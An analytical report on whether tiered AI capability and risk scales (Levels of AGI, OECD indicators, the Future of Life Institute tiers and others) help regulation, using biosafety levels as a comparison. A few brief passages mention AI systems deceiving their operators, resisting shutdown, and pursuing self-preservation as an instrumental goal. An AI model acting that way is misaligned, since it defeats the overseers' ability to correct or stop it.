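# Tiered definitions of AI capability and risk: do they help or hinder regulation?

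## What are capability levels and risk tiers, and how do they enter a rule?

A tiered scheme sorts AI systems into ordered classes and treats each class differently. Capability levels grade what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. Risk tiers are classes in a law or company policy, each with its own set of duties. The European Union's AI Act uses risk tiers. Levels of AGI, a scale from researchers at Google DeepMind, uses capability levels to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels combine the two, since the company has promised a given set of safeguards when a model reaches a given capability.

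Tiering was used in other fields before AI. Laboratories that handle germs have used numbered biosafety levels since the 1980s, and Anthropic modeled the name and rough outline of its AI safety levels on them. Biosafety levels are a good first example because they have been in use long enough for their faults to show.

### The anatomy of a scheme

Every tiered scheme has three parts: an attribute to grade, thresholds that separate the classes, and a consequence for each class.

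In biosafety, the attribute is how dangerous a germ is. US practice sorts the bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites that cause human disease into four risk groups. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from the US National Institutes of Health, lists the grading factors, including severity of illness, fatality rate, infectious dose, rate of transmission, existing immunity, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. The thresholds are verbal descriptions. For example, Risk Group 1, in the NIH wording that the University of Illinois reproduces, holds agents "not associated with disease in healthy adult humans". Lists of representative species supplement these descriptions. The laboratory has to assess any germ that isn't listed, rather than assign it to Group 1 by default.

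The consequence is a biosafety level from 1 to 4, which LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* describes as a set of containment precautions. In the United States, the levels come from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH first issued in 1984. Each level combines building design, safety equipment and working practice, with stricter protections at higher levels.

Germs and laboratories are each ranked on a four-level scale, and people assume that a Group 3 germ must need a level 3 laboratory. NIH calls the two scales "related but not equivalent". The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) traces the misconception to its own earlier editions, which classified germs and laboratories side by side. It points out that the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the people doing it. Most laboratory infections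 in recent years came from human factors rather than equipment failure.

According to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), the new edition discards both risk groups and biosafety levels. It still grades precautions as core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from the biosafety professionals' association ABSA, matches the heightened measures to the old levels 2 and 3 and maximum containment to level 4. The germ no longer automatically determines the precautions, because a laboratory must first assess the particular job. The United States has kept both sets of numbers and requires an assessment alongside them, though NIH is taking comments until 19 October 2026 on whether risk groups remain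 a useful baseline.

AI governance schemes often impose a fixed set of duties automatically when a model crosses a threshold. Whether this is sensible depends on how closely the property being graded tracks the harm.

### Capability and risk

WHO's glossary defines a hazard as something that could do harm. It becomes a risk only when someone considers how likely and how severe the harm would be. The virus that causes COVID-19 is a single hazard, but WHO (2021) observes that people run rapid tests for it outside laboratories, while those who grow it work under heightened controls.

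A model's capability is a hazard in this sense. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, compares a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds with it. *Mapping AI Policy* also notes that the same detailed knowledge of virology could speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who is using it and why. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, gives the example of industrial robots and vending machines, which can both manipulate their physical surroundings but which nobody would regulate the same way.

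Risk depends on safeguards and on who is exposed, as well as on use. A company that checks its customers' identities and blocks dangerous requests can offer a model at lower risk than one that gives the same model to anybody. NIH's risk groups assume a healthy adult, and the draft policy warns that a pregnant or immunocompromised person may be more susceptible to the same agent. Likewise, a chatbot that is harmless to most adults may be harmful to a distressed teenager.

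US biosecurity policy has moved in the same direction. On 28 July 2026 the White House released new restrictions on the most dangerous life-science research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that they replace oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on the potential consequences of the research.

Capability is an imperfect guide to risk, but regulators can act on it early, which is the main reason to consider it alongside use. A university biosafety committee can read a research protocol before the work begins, whereas nobody reads in advance everything that millions of people will ask a general-purpose model. *Mapping AI Policy* argues that controls near the start of the supply chain, on chips, cloud computing or training data, often suit harms that can be recognised without knowing the context, such as the production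 of child sexual abuse material. It regards truly context-independent harms as rare. Controls on the businesses that deploy AI can separate good uses from bad ones, but somebody then has to monitor those uses, which is expensive and sometimes intrusive.

### Scales that inform and scales that bind

Levels of AGI presents a descriptive scale, which is meant to inform people and attaches no duties to a grade. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels form a trigger scale, in which reaching a threshold triggers a safeguard. The difference lies in how people use a scale, so a scale can change from one type to the other without any change to its wording.

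For example, the engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in a technical standard, and Schuett reports that policy makers in both the US and the EU have adopted those definitions. The American biosafety manual has also entered regulation, although its editors have always called it advisory. CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories 5th Edition* (2009) acknowledged that legislation and regulation had made compliance mandatory in some circumstances. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* repeats that the manual is not a regulatory document, although some may use it as one. At a workshop on the sixth edition, its co-editor Paul Meechan said that other countries had used the manual as a basis for regulation while it remained guidance in the US (National Academies' *Workshop Discussion*).

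People who publish a descriptive scale for AI should expect the same. A loosely worded threshold does little damage in a chart, but lawyers will dispute its wording once a fine depends on it.

### How levels get into policy

The least formal way for a scale to enter a rule is through shared vocabulary, when officials and companies use its terms in speeches, consultations and contracts. This still has legal effects, because courts in many jurisdictions read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that a judge may therefore take "frontier AI", a term for the most capable models of the day, to mean something no specialist intended. That review found 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, so specialists don't all agree on the meanings either.

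Levels can also determine who a rule covers. NIH's draft policy does not cover experiments with naturally occurring Group 1 agents, so for work with naturally occurring agents, the line between Groups 1 and 2 decides whether a laboratory has any duties under the policy.

For laboratories that a rule covers, a level can trigger a particular duty. NIH would require institutions to notify it of any incident in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory, including a potential exposure, within 24 hours or as soon as they learn of it, and to submit a full report within 30 days. At level 2, an exposure would trigger the duty if the worker needs treatment specific to the germ, beyond basic first aid. An institution would not normally have to report a bite from a level 2 laboratory animal. It would have to report confirmed or suspected infections and compliance violations at every level. The policy is not a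 statute, but NIH makes compliance a condition of its grants, and an institution that ignores the policy can lose its funding.

Finally, levels can serve as a format for reporting. Institutions would have to state in their filings whether they run level 3 or level 4 laboratories. They would also have to report incidents on a required template. They may currently use any format, according to the table of proposed changes in NIH (2026). NIH plans to publish an annual summary of incidents so that people can spot trends, which is hard when institutions describe incidents in different ways.

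Much more depends on the exact threshold in some of these routes than in others. Two experts can disagree by a whole level and still have a useful conversation, but a court deciding whether a company broke the law needs a yes or no answer.

### Model, use or company

A legislator can define a rule's scope by model, use, or company. A rule about models might cover every system above some level of capability, while a rule about uses might cover any system that screens job applicants, however simple. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, apply to companies. They require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Rules about uses apply closest to where harm occurs, but they leave the regulator with many people to supervise. There are far fewer frontier developers, and they can act before a model reaches anyone,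 although they know less about what customers will do with it.

Drafters can combine these elements. Schuett gives the example of a regulation that applies to facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Each added element excludes some harmless systems.

Capability and risk are both hard to measure, so drafters often use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for them. The usual proxy for models is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For companies it may be revenue. Compute is a practical proxy because cloud providers already meter it to bill customers, and because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that outsiders can detect, in some cases from satellite images.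 A capability test, by contrast, needs a finished model and agreement about what to test.

Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is only part of risk. A duty triggered by compute can therefore miss the harm if compute is a poor measure of capability, or if capability is a poor measure of risk. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, so a harmful model can fall below the threshold. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls the general problem governance misspecification, meaning that a legal term drifts away from its intended purpose. Its example is the American export control on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. The threshold began at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. Even so, the controls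 became steadily less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

### Naming the risk before the technology

Most of these schemes are based on an idea that lawyers call risk-based regulation. The regulator concentrates on the activities that pose the highest risk and lightens the burden on the rest. NIH's draft does both. It extends oversight from genetic engineering to biohazards generally, but lets a single committee member approve work with ordinary Group 2 germs, which the current guidelines forbid. Work with Group 3 and 4 germs goes to the full committee. Work with new agents that have no classification or containment recommendation also needs approval from NIH, so work whose risk is unknown moves up a tier.

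Schuett concludes from the same idea that legislators should decide which risk they want to reduce before they try to define "AI", and that they may then find they do not need the word. He derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US legal principles and from good legislative practice. A definition should not catch harmless cases or miss harmful ones, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. He then scores existing definitions of AI against the alternatives, and says that the scoring is subjective.

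| Requirement met? | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harmless cases | No | No | Yes | No |
| Catches harmful cases | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Capability scores well in this table, but the examples behind the score are mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether a machine can physically act on its surroundings. Capability levels are a matter of degree, so the good score for precision does not apply to them. Schuett himself doubts that anyone could define general intelligence beyond the human level precisely enough for a statute, and suggests naming narrower abilities instead, such as repeated self-improvement.

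Courts cope with many vague words in law, but Schuett argues that "AI" is among the vaguest and that leaving its definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Recent American lawmaking gives him some support. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*. The press has described both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, though Colorado's law is about discrimination by automated decision systems and California's is about catastrophes. Copying one would not prevent the harm that the other addresses.

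### The case for tiers and the case against

Supporters of tiers argue that AI systems vary too much to be regulated as a single category. "AI" means different things to regulators, developers and the public, who need terms they all understand the same way. Without tiers, supporters say, a legislature can only impose the same duties on a spam filter and a model that could help someone attack a power grid, or regulate neither. Tiers would let it exempt the spam filter, place the most demanding duties on systems that could do the most harm, and tell developers in advance which duties will apply as their systems improve.

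Critics reply that a numbered level looks like a measurement even when it is a judgement, and that a judgement is a poor basis for a legal duty. The technology also moves faster than legislatures do, so a threshold that was sensible when passed may soon catch ordinary systems or miss dangerous ones. Researchers may then have to fill in forms or wait for permission to do work that threatens nobody. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that controls on chips, the bluntest kind, could throttle AI development altogether, holding back medical research and climate modeling along with weapons work.

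## What do the published scales of AI capability measure?

Since 2023, researchers, companies and international bodies have published at least six scales for grading AI systems. Most compare a system with people, though they differ in which people and which tasks they use. Others grade how much a system does without supervision. One, from the Future of Life Institute, combines several traits and attaches legal duties to the result.

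A regulator needs a scale that would lead two officials working separately to put the same system at the same level. Most of these scales probably wouldn't do that. They leave important words undefined, so the officials could disagree before anyone runs a test.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed the best-known scale, Levels of AGI. They first released it in November 2023 and revised it in September 2025. They began with nine existing definitions of AGI, most of which concern what a system can accomplish. They kept that focus, partly because scientists have no agreed test for machine consciousness. They also grade a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because law or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use.

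The scale measures performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. A narrow system has a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills, but doesn't need to do physical ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
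|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
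| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The 2025 revision renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but still describes the language models of September 2023. Those models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level and did most other tasks at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

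"Levels of AGI" proposes shared definitions in the hope of helping policymakers and regulators set clear criteria. However, the paper doesn't predict that risk will rise steadily with level. A general system at the Expert level would probably make fewer mistakes than a Competent one, but it would also threaten more jobs. The paper expects most concerns about systems deceiving their operators to arise at level 4 and above. It also warns that the order in which a system acquires skills matters, since one that mastered chemical engineering before ethical reasoning might be dangerous. If that system's overall level were still modest, a duty attached to the overall level would miss it.

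A system's rating can also depend on how skilled its users are. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. They add that it may only be Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best work. A regulator worried about skilled criminals would want the higher rating, while one writing consumer advice would want the lower.

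### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most tasks. Morris and colleagues call the exact share an open research question. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also do not list the tasks.

Much depends on the figure. Suppose a panel tests one system on ten tasks and compares it with skilled adults on each.

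| Task | System's percentile |
|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 99 |
| Writing software | 97 |
| Translating | 96 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 94 |
| Searching case law | 92 |
| Writing short essays | 91 |
| Interpreting medical notes | 74 |
| Planning a project | 58 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 35 |
| Learning an unfamiliar skill | 10 |

If "most" means six tasks, the system's sixth-best result determines its level. That result is at the 91st percentile, for short essays, so the system is Expert. If "most" means seven or eight tasks, the system is Competent. If it means nine, the system is only Emerging, because its ninth-best result is at the 35th percentile. The same test results can therefore place the same system at any of three levels.

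The system's rating also depends on which tasks are on the list. Suppose the panel drops the two tasks on which the system scores lowest and splits software into three tasks, and the system scores at the 97th percentile on each. Its ninth-best result is then the 74th percentile, so it rises from Emerging to Competent even on the strict count. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. They emphasise learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. If a regulator made either compulsory, this system would be Emerging under any counting rule.

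The rating also depends on the comparison group. A system at the 97th percentile among everyone who can program might be at the 60th among professional programmers. That one change would lower the sixth-best result to the 74th percentile and the system's rating from Expert to Competent. A company with a fine or a licence at stake would argue about all of these choices, and could do so without disputing a single test score. Errors in the scores themselves are a further problem.

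A regulator could settle these questions by fixing the tasks, the comparison group and the required share in a schedule to the law. The schedule would need updating, because Morris and colleagues think any benchmark for general ability must keep adding new tasks. Alternatively, the regulator could ignore the overall level and use the individual results. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish the levels a model reaches on different tasks. A duty could then depend on performance on one named task, such as troubleshooting work with viruses, which is closer to Schuett's advice to name narrow abilities in a statute.

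### The OECD's nine indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises definitions such as DeepMind's "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and hard to measure in practice. The OECD instead describes in words what a system at each level can do, in nine domains that cover the abilities people use at work.

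Each domain has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that computer scientists solved long ago, such as retrieving a web page. Level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, which gives the state of the art in November 2024, every domain is at level 2 or 3:

| Level in November 2024 | Domains |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
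| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; robotic intelligence |

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The experts rate AI at the highest level at which it performs reliably. They use formal tests where these exist, and otherwise competitions or studies of individual systems. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, so the experts rely more on their own judgement in those areas. The OECD acknowledges this and invites researchers who disagree with the ratings to get in touch.

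The vague word "most" appears in this scale too. The *Overview* says a system must reliably have most aspects of the capability described at a level, while *Constructing a framework* requires all aspects up to that level. The experts rated large language models at level 3 for language although the models reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn as they went along. Under the stricter wording, those failings would have kept the models at level 2.

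A bigger problem for a regulator would be that the ratings describe the best AI of any kind in each domain, so no single product has the published profile. Creativity was rated level 3 because of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models were rated level 2. For problem solving, the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1, behind the older rule-based programs that plan logistics. A law that imposed duties at "level 3 for creativity" would therefore need a separate assessment of each product, and the OECD hasn't published a procedure for assessing individual products.

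Level 3 in one domain does not mean the same as level 3 in another. Some of the scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, which the OECD lists among the things to fix. The levels also differ for similar abilities. The knowledge scale puts overcoming language models' tendency to invent facts at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts the critical evaluation of knowledge, which is much the same ability, at level 3. The OECD also acknowledges that the clustering at levels 2 and 3 is partly a product of the design, because the experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones.

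The OECD released the indicators as a beta version and promised a full version once it had collected feedback and decided how to update them. It planned a first update for early 2026 and a monthly survey of experts from the same year. OECD (2026) uses the indicators to compare the nine capabilities with the requirements of different occupations, and finds that current AI comes closest to administrative work and routine information processing. This is a sensible use for a descriptive scale, since an economist can correct a wrong rating the following year.

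### Stages and scores

In 2024, OpenAI told its staff about a five-level scale: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale for measuring how smart their AI models*, the company placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1. It claimed to be close to level 2, meaning a system that could match a person with a PhD at basic problem solving.

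The stages are now mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate a common fault, which is ranking different kinds of things that have no fixed order. A chatbot is a type of product, solving problems like a PhD is an ability, and acting as an agent is a matter of independence. An agent that books the wrong flight is at level 3, while a brilliant model that only answers questions is at level 2. A rule that got stricter at each stage would regulate the booking agent more heavily than the brilliant model.

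Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, score AI systems as a percentage instead of assigning them levels. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They divide those abilities into ten areas worth ten percentage points each, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, and use tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

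This is the easiest of the scales to apply. An official can run the tests and add up the points without deciding what "most" means. But a total can hide a serious gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a model with full marks everywhere else would reach 90% while still being unable to remember the previous day's work. The equal weights are also difficult to defend as a basis for legal duties. Hearing is relevant to the definition, which is meant to measure how far AI is from a human mind, but it has little to do with catastrophe. If a law set its threshold at 60%, a company could raise a model from 57% to above the threshold by improving its hearing.

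### Independence as a separate scale

Capability and independence are different things, since the owner of a very capable system can still make it ask permission for everything. Morris and colleagues therefore give autonomy its own scale, with six levels:

| Autonomy level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts of it |
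| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when the person asks |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI share the work as equals |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and the person guides it or does some parts |
| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous |

Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. Morris and colleagues note that a driving examiner would have good reason to use an ordinary car even if fully self-driving ones were everywhere. They expect level 5 autonomy to become practical only with general systems at the Exceptional level or above. The 2025 revision still lists autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", but companies already sell agents that work unattended.

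Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous system, which they call level 5, acts as its users intend and consults them when necessary. An unreliable agent that someone leaves running overnight doesn't fit this description, although regulators would worry about it most. Anyone using level 5 in a rule would have to specify whether it covers every system that works unsupervised or only those that can do so safely.

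*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades an agent's autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest of the five levels, the user is an operator who directs the work. At the next four, the user is a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who signs off on important steps, and finally an observer who can watch the agent and stop it. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision and proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run.

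An official could apply much of this scale by examining a product's controls, without percentiles or a panel of experts. But the resulting level is a poor measure of danger, because an agent that sorts holiday photographs and an agent that attacks computer networks can both leave the user as an observer. The scale would work best for a narrow duty that makes sense for any unattended system, such as keeping logs or providing an emergency stop. Even then, a customer may be able to change the level with one setting, so regulators would have to specify whether the developer is responsible for the default or for the most permissive option.

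### A scale with duties attached

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, published *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* in February 2025. It proposes regulation based on a scale of this kind, and the institute compares the proposal to the five-tier American classification of drugs.

The proposal uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and assesses whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The institute argues that each trait is manageable by itself, but that control becomes difficult when all three combine, as they currently do only in humans. It defines each trait and gives examples of what does and doesn't qualify.

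| Trait | A system is strong if it | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight | Autonomous vehicles, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks it had no specific training for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, autonomous vehicles |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at its best tasks and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

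The number of strong traits gives the risk tier, from 0 to 3. A separate cap on computing power creates a tier 4.

| Tier | Systems covered | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three traits | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including simulated attacks with and without access to the system's internals |
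| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Authorities must approve the company's assessment, which has to show that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | The national authority must approve a safety and security plan in advance | Authorities must certify a formal verification of cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use |
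| 4 | Over 10^27 FLOP for training, or over 10^20 FLOP per second when running | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The training duties fall to the authority with jurisdiction over the developer. The deployment duties involve the authorities of every country where people can use the system. Tier 3 requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.

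A current frontier model running inside a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, belongs in tier 3 because it is strong in all three traits (autonomy, generality and intelligence). The user describes a goal, and the agent reads the existing files, writes code, runs it and fixes whatever fails. The user can choose to approve each command, but the agent can also work for hours on many-step tasks without significant oversight, which makes it strong in autonomy. The institute already counts GPT-4 as strong in generality and o3 as strong in intelligence, and a current frontier model is more capable than either.

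Before training the model, the developer would have needed official approval for its safety plan. Before selling the agent in France, Brazil and Japan, the developer would have to give each country's authorities a proof that the system is controllable, including that it will never resist being turned off. Nobody knows how to prove this about a large language model. It is also unclear how to specify "robustness to malicious use" mathematically, since the same request for code may come from a security engineer or a thief. The Future of Life Institute itself describes today's models as "unverifiable black-box neural networks", and hopes that future AI will write software that people can verify instead.

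For now, tier 3 amounts to a ban on general-purpose agents, although it looks like a safety standard. The institute might not mind, because it believes that nobody knows how to control AGI and that AI tools built for specific problems can deliver almost all of the benefits. A legislator who agrees should defend the ban openly. Telling companies that they can comply by working harder on safety would be misleading, because the required method doesn't exist.

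The agent might also fall into tier 4. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is over 10^27 FLOP. The proposal also doesn't specify whether its cap on running a model applies to one copy or to the whole service. That cap, 10^20 FLOP per second, is roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. A single copy needs far fewer chips, but a company with enough customers could reach the cap by serving them all.

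The tiers are also hard to apply in time, because registration and approval come before training, while autonomy, generality and intelligence are properties of the finished system. A developer would have to predict them, and one that predicted badly might train a tier 3 model without approval. Compute doesn't have this problem, because a company knows roughly how much it plans to use.

Someone other than the developer may also make a model autonomous. A company could sell the same model as a chatbot that answers one question at a time, which puts it in tier 2 with o3. A customer could then turn it into a tier 3 system by writing a short program that feeds the model's answers back to it and lets it run commands. The proposal doesn't specify whether the customer must then give the authorities a proof, or whether the developer should have planned for this from the start.

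At the lower end, the count includes systems that pose no threat to anyone. Stockfish, a free chess program that plays better than any human, is strong in intelligence by the same reasoning that puts AlphaFold in tier 1. It would need a safety audit in every country where people can download it. The institute's own examples list MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari video games, as both general and intelligent. That puts it in tier 2 with o3, so DeepMind would have to show a regulator that the risk of major harm from it is acceptably low. The institute says it wants to avoid "innovation-stifling governmental overreach", and exempting systems with no plausible route to serious harm would help.

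The proposal's yes-or-no questions are easier to answer than questions about percentiles, and its lists of examples on both sides of a line are useful to officials and courts. It also accounts for the greater risk of a model that can act by itself, which a scale of performance alone would not.

### One agent on every scale

The same coding agent can rank near the bottom of one scale and near the top of another. On a strict count of tasks, Levels of AGI could rate it Emerging, the first of five levels of AI, while the Future of Life Institute's definitions put it in the highest tier that doesn't depend on compute. Much of the gap comes from how the two treat uneven ability. Levels of AGI requires a given performance on most tasks, so weak areas hold a system back, whereas the institute requires only expert performance across "a broad range", so a system can qualify despite failing at many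 other tasks.

Experts also disagree about the evidence. In late 2024 the OECD's group judged an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited o1's successor, o3, with human-level reasoning. The newer model was better, but part of the disagreement is about whether occasional foolish mistakes should disqualify a system that solves difficult problems. A regulator concerned with reliability would disqualify it, but one concerned with misuse might not, because a criminal can try again when the first answer is wrong.

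The scales also disagree about where they end. The OECD suggests level 5 in all nine domains, including robotics and the handling of objects, as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out. A program that outperformed every human at all mental work but had no body would be a superintelligence on their scale, yet it would not meet the OECD's suggested benchmark for AGI. If a law attached duties to "AGI" without defining it, a court would have to choose between these definitions.

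The table below applies each scale's published definitions to the agent. The OECD and Hendrycks entries give the latest ratings of older models, because a newer model would need a new assessment.

| Scale | Where the agent belongs | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, performance | Anywhere from Emerging to Expert | Which tasks count, and how many are "most" |
| Levels of AGI, autonomy | Up to level 5 when unattended | The user's settings, and whether level 5 requires good judgement |
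| OECD indicators | No overall level; language models of 2024 had 3 for language, 2 for creativity and 1 for problem solving | Expert judgement in each domain |
| OpenAI's five stages | Level 3, agents | Whether it acts independently |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No score yet; GPT-5 had 57% | Ten equally weighted areas |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | User as operator, approver or observer | The product's controls and the user's settings |
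| Future of Life Institute | Tier 3, or tier 4 if it exceeds the compute cap | Three strong traits, then compute |

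## Do levels reduce misunderstanding?

Supporters of levels argue that people misunderstand each other because they use terms such as "AGI" and "high risk" to mean different things. One official may use "high risk" to mean software that screens job applicants, while another means a model that could help someone build a weapon. An ordered scale with written definitions would require each of them to specify which they mean. They could then argue about evidence, such as whether a system outperforms 90% of skilled adults, rather than about terminology.

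*Levels of AGI* (Morris, 2024), a short summary by the scale's lead author, argues that levels reduce misunderstanding. Morris claims that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions of AGI, though she uses the number as a figure of speech and it doesn't come from a survey.

There is good evidence that people use the same words to mean different things, but much less evidence that a scale fixes the problem. We found no controlled study of whether capability levels improve policymakers' understanding of AI, though a dedicated search might find one. The closest evidence comes from driving automation, where engineers and regulators have used numbered levels for years and researchers have asked drivers what they believe about it.

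### Different meanings for the same words

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often compare it with human performance. They suggest that this comparison may draw policymakers' attention towards future threats. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey of public attitudes, warns that people who worry about AI making decisions may be imagining an autonomous general intelligence, when most systems in use are ordinary statistical models.

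Even experts' forecasts depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, the equivalent date was 2116 (Aguilera Briones, 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. An official who saw only the later date would think the problem much less urgent than one who saw only the earlier date.

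The survey defined both terms and the gap still appeared, so this isn't quite the problem that levels are supposed to solve. Clear definitions can reveal that people's beliefs are inconsistent, but they may not resolve the inconsistency.

Experts also differ in which terms they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. A system could qualify as Competent on Levels of AGI while falling far short of that, so readers would have to check the definitions before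 comparing the survey with another source's forecast about "AGI".

### Agreement on headings, disagreement underneath

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares eight government policies from the EU, the US and China with 16 policies in which nine AI developers say what customers may not do with their models. It sorts every risk mentioned in these policies into a tree with four broad headings at the top and 314 specific risks at the bottom.

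The companies agree on many of the headings but differ on what falls under them. All of them prohibit harassment, for example, but no company names more than six of the 11 forms listed across their policies, which include threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Under the heading of celebrating suffering, Cohere bans belittling victims, Mistral bans denying atrocities such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu ban whitewashing wars of aggression. Two officials could therefore agree that a chatbot mustn't celebrate suffering but have different outputs in mind.

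Different wording can also make agreement hard to see. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of a profession. In the comparison, these count as largely the same concern.

Governments look more alike. The three compared share broad categories such as privacy violations and automated decision-making, and their detailed concerns overlap too. On automated decisions, all three mention algorithmic bias, mistakes and a lack of human oversight. The finding of hidden differences therefore applies to companies. However, the American policy in the comparison was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the governments may have less in common now.

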